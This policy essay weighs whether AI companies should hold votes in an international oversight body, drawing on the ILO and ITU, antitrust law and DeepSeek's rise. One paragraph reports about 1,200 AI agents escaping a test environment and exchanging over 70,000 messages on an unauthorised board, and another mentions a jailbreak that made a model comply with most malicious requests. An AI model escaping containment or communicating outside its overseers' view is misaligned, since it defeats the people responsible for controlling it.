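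0.25 + 0.50 × g ≥ 0.667

That requires g to be at least five-sixths. Employers can therefore make a rule much harder to pass, but they cannot block it alone.

Individual companies do not hold the employer seats at the International Labour Organization. Governments choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the most representative national organisations, so a small firm is represented only through its federation. The system also relies on employers being independent of the state. During the Cold War, Western employers objected that Soviet factory directors were in effect government officials. The United States cited the erosion of separate representation for governments, employers and workers as one reason for leaving the organisation in 1977, and returned in 1980.

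The ITU takes the opposite approach. Companies join as sector members, pay dues and write much of the technical detail of telecommunications standards in study groups, but only states elect the leadership and vote on treaties and on standards that affect regulation. Small firms can join for a lower fee. Several hundred companies can take part this way because admitting one more has very little effect on the others.

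Companies influence ITU standards even though they cannot vote. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2019 that Chinese firms, including ZTE and Dahua, were shaping proposed ITU standards for facial recognition. Governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy because they lack the staff to write their own. A weak member state can therefore end up with rules drafted by a company.

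### The case for company seats

Companies know things that governments do not. The UN panel complained about this gap, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed it clearly. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes how about 1,200 agents escaped a test environment and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board. The best evidence of what happened was in OpenAI's records.

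Companies also control the systems. After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training and slowed other development, which a foreign government could not have made it do. An executive who takes part in the talks can promise a change and carry it out the same week. The White House accord was also reached quickly. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta pitched it to Trump at a state dinner for Xi and then drafted it. The companies signed it before the end of the month.

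But the agreement could be reached quickly partly because it is one page long and commits the companies to little they had not already accepted in principle. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* notes that it has no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply. Two weeks later, around 400 scientists from 34 countries called voluntary commitments insufficient and asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, CNA reported.

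Companies' knowledge and control are good reasons to include them in discussions and require them to answer questions, but weaker reasons to give them votes. A government can get evidence from a company by summoning it as a witness, and a company can promise to pause its own training without having a vote on anyone else's.

### The case against

The drafting of the accord is an obvious example of the risk of capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. *The “Safety” Cartel*, by the commentator aicentral, describes a less visible form, in which a company that helps set the safety threshold for a kind of model can influence when a competitor's model clears it. The article also points out that leading companies own parts of one another. Microsoft has about 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each have a stake in Anthropic. Every company on the Frontier Model Forum's six-seat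 board except Meta has therefore invested in another member or received investment from one.

Company votes can also give a state a second helping of influence. SCSP's proposed G20 forum would have given states twice as many votes as companies. In the earlier example, seven American companies, four Chinese and one Emirati qualified. If each company had an equal vote and sided with its home government, the United States would control:

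(2/3 × 7/29) + (1/3 × 7/12) ≈ 36%

| Home state | Share of the states' votes | Share of all votes, with its companies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 24% | 36% |
| China | 14% | 20% |
| United Arab Emirates | 3% | 5% |
| India | 3% | 2% |

The American share rises by half, and India, with no qualifying company, loses a third of its small share. Companies do not always side with their governments. For example, Anthropic and the US Commerce Department were in open conflict in June 2026. Chinese companies have much less freedom to oppose Beijing, so the assumption that companies side with their governments fits them better.

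Nobody elected these companies, and their directors answer to shareholders. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's co-founder, wrote that the rules "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies". Cohere competes with them, so he has a commercial interest too. He also sits on the AI for Good commission, which suggests he objects to a closed group of companies writing the rules, not to companies taking part.

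The International Labour Organization deals with some of these problems by giving workers as many votes as employers. An AI body would struggle to do the same, because the people AI affects have no organisations as established as trade unions. Until they do, a body that makes binding rules would do better to follow the ITU's arrangement and let companies draft, testify and object, but leave voting to governments.

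### What competitors may agree among themselves

Competition law supports the same conclusion. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction of output. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who proposed such a slowdown in September 2026, said companies would need "a narrow waiver" from the government for certain safety conversations.

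The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, saying that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google and saw no need for an exemption.

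Companies can share some information with little antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* uses a 2014 government statement on cybersecurity as its model, under which competitors can exchange technical information about threats and weaknesses as long as they don't share information about prices, output or strategy. Reports of AI incidents fit that model fairly well, but agreements about release dates or the pace of training do not, although each company may still slow down on its own.

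A 1978 Supreme Court case makes the safety argument harder to use. A society of engineers had defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of specialists by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, one specialist cites the case as a reason agencies should not weigh safety benefits against lost competition. Most of the panel opposed a formal antitrust exemption but wanted official guidance.

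That guidance is scarce. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have been working on a replacement. The Justice Department reopened its system of advance opinions in July 2026, then four weeks later withdrew an opinion it had given a company in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). A company could not be sure how long such an opinion would last. American approval would not bind competition authorities in Europe or China.

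Incumbents can misuse their votes even when every company has one. In 1980 American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a private fire-safety association, whose electrical code many states adopted as law. The recruits helped defeat a proposal to allow plastic pipe, by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies said that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the steel companies could not claim the protection American law gives to companies lobbying a government.

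An international body could avoid much of this by leaving decisions about pace to governments. If states set a legal limit on training, companies could comply without making an agreement with their rivals.

### DeepSeek as a test case

The steel companies were keeping out a new product. An AI body also has to deal with new developers, and the Chinese company DeepSeek shows how quickly one can appear.

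| Date | DeepSeek | Company bodies |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Founded, with money from a hedge fund | Four companies announce the Frontier Model Forum |
| May 2024 | Releases V2, whose low price sets off a price war in China | Amazon and Meta join the Forum, and 16 companies sign in Seoul |
| December 2024 | Signs a Chinese industry safety pledge and releases V3 | No new Forum member |
| January 2025 | Releases R1, and Nvidia loses nearly $600 billion in market value in one day | No new Forum member |
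| March 2025 | Releases an improved V3 | Forum members agree to share information on threats |

DeepSeek caused a worldwide shock 18 months after its founding. The organisers of the Seoul summit collected signatures from three Chinese companies in all. DeepSeek was not one of them, although its prices were already forcing larger Chinese rivals to cut theirs.

The Frontier Model Forum would have noticed DeepSeek even later. The Forum's *Our mission* requires a frontier model to outperform every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. In December 2024, that meant outperforming the original GPT-4 and its contemporaries. By DeepSeek's own figures, V3 did so, and V2 probably had not. DeepSeek would therefore have met the capability test around 26 December 2024, 25 days before it released R1.

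DeepSeek would then have failed the safety-record test, because it had published no framework for managing severe risks. A company that rises in 18 months has had little time to build a record, and DeepSeek seems to have given safety work a low priority. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. The testers work for a government that sees DeepSeek as a rival, but the gap is too large to dismiss easily.

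The criteria thus kept out a developer that could have benefited from the members' advice, though DeepSeek might not have taken it and the members had reasons not to offer it. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. The Forum published a paper on this practice, known as adversarial distillation, in February 2026. Its members have a legitimate interest in stopping others from copying their models, but a group that coordinates its defence against newcomers is badly placed to decide which of them should join.

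Newcomers would qualify sooner under a looser definition. If the Forum compared new models with those at least 24 months old, DeepSeek would have qualified with its first general model in November 2023, which easily beat GPT-3. Dozens of other companies would have qualified too, and most of them never became important. A body that admitted them all could not safely discuss how to make a model produce a weapon.

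### A place for small firms

Open membership works well when members have no secrets to keep. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which develops common standards so that AI agents can work together, reached 305 members in less than a year, including the Chinese company Ant Group and a Canadian bank. It sorts members into gold, silver and associate tiers. Such standards become more useful as more companies adopt them.

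A safety body could use tiers too, based on what members need to know. The Forum has already proposed sorting the results of biological safety tests into those that developers should publish, those that only trusted experts should see, and those that should stay private. A start-up with 20 engineers could use a warning that a certain jailbreak defeats many companies' models, but it has no use for details of what a model can do with a pathogen, and security alone justifies limiting who sees them.

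An oversight body could admit any developer to an outer tier in return for a low fee, a contact person and a promise to report serious incidents. A developer would move to the inner tier once its models passed a published capability threshold and it met security requirements. Outside evaluators should make that decision, because existing members would otherwise be judging a competitor.

Safety duties should depend on what a model can do, not on the size of its developer. DeepSeek had only about 200 employees when it released V3. The internal team, outside auditor and independent board committee in the White House accord would cost such a company far more, in proportion to its size, than they cost Google. If regulators copied the accord into law, as its text suggests they might, they could unintentionally protect the signatories from competition. The body could instead pay for a shared pool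 of auditors, much as the organisation proposed by Trager and colleagues would monitor companies for developing states.

A newcomer can still decline to join. DeepSeek signed a safety pledge in China, but it could have ignored an invitation from its American rivals without consequence. An oversight body that included China could ask Beijing to impose the duties by law, which a club of companies cannot do.
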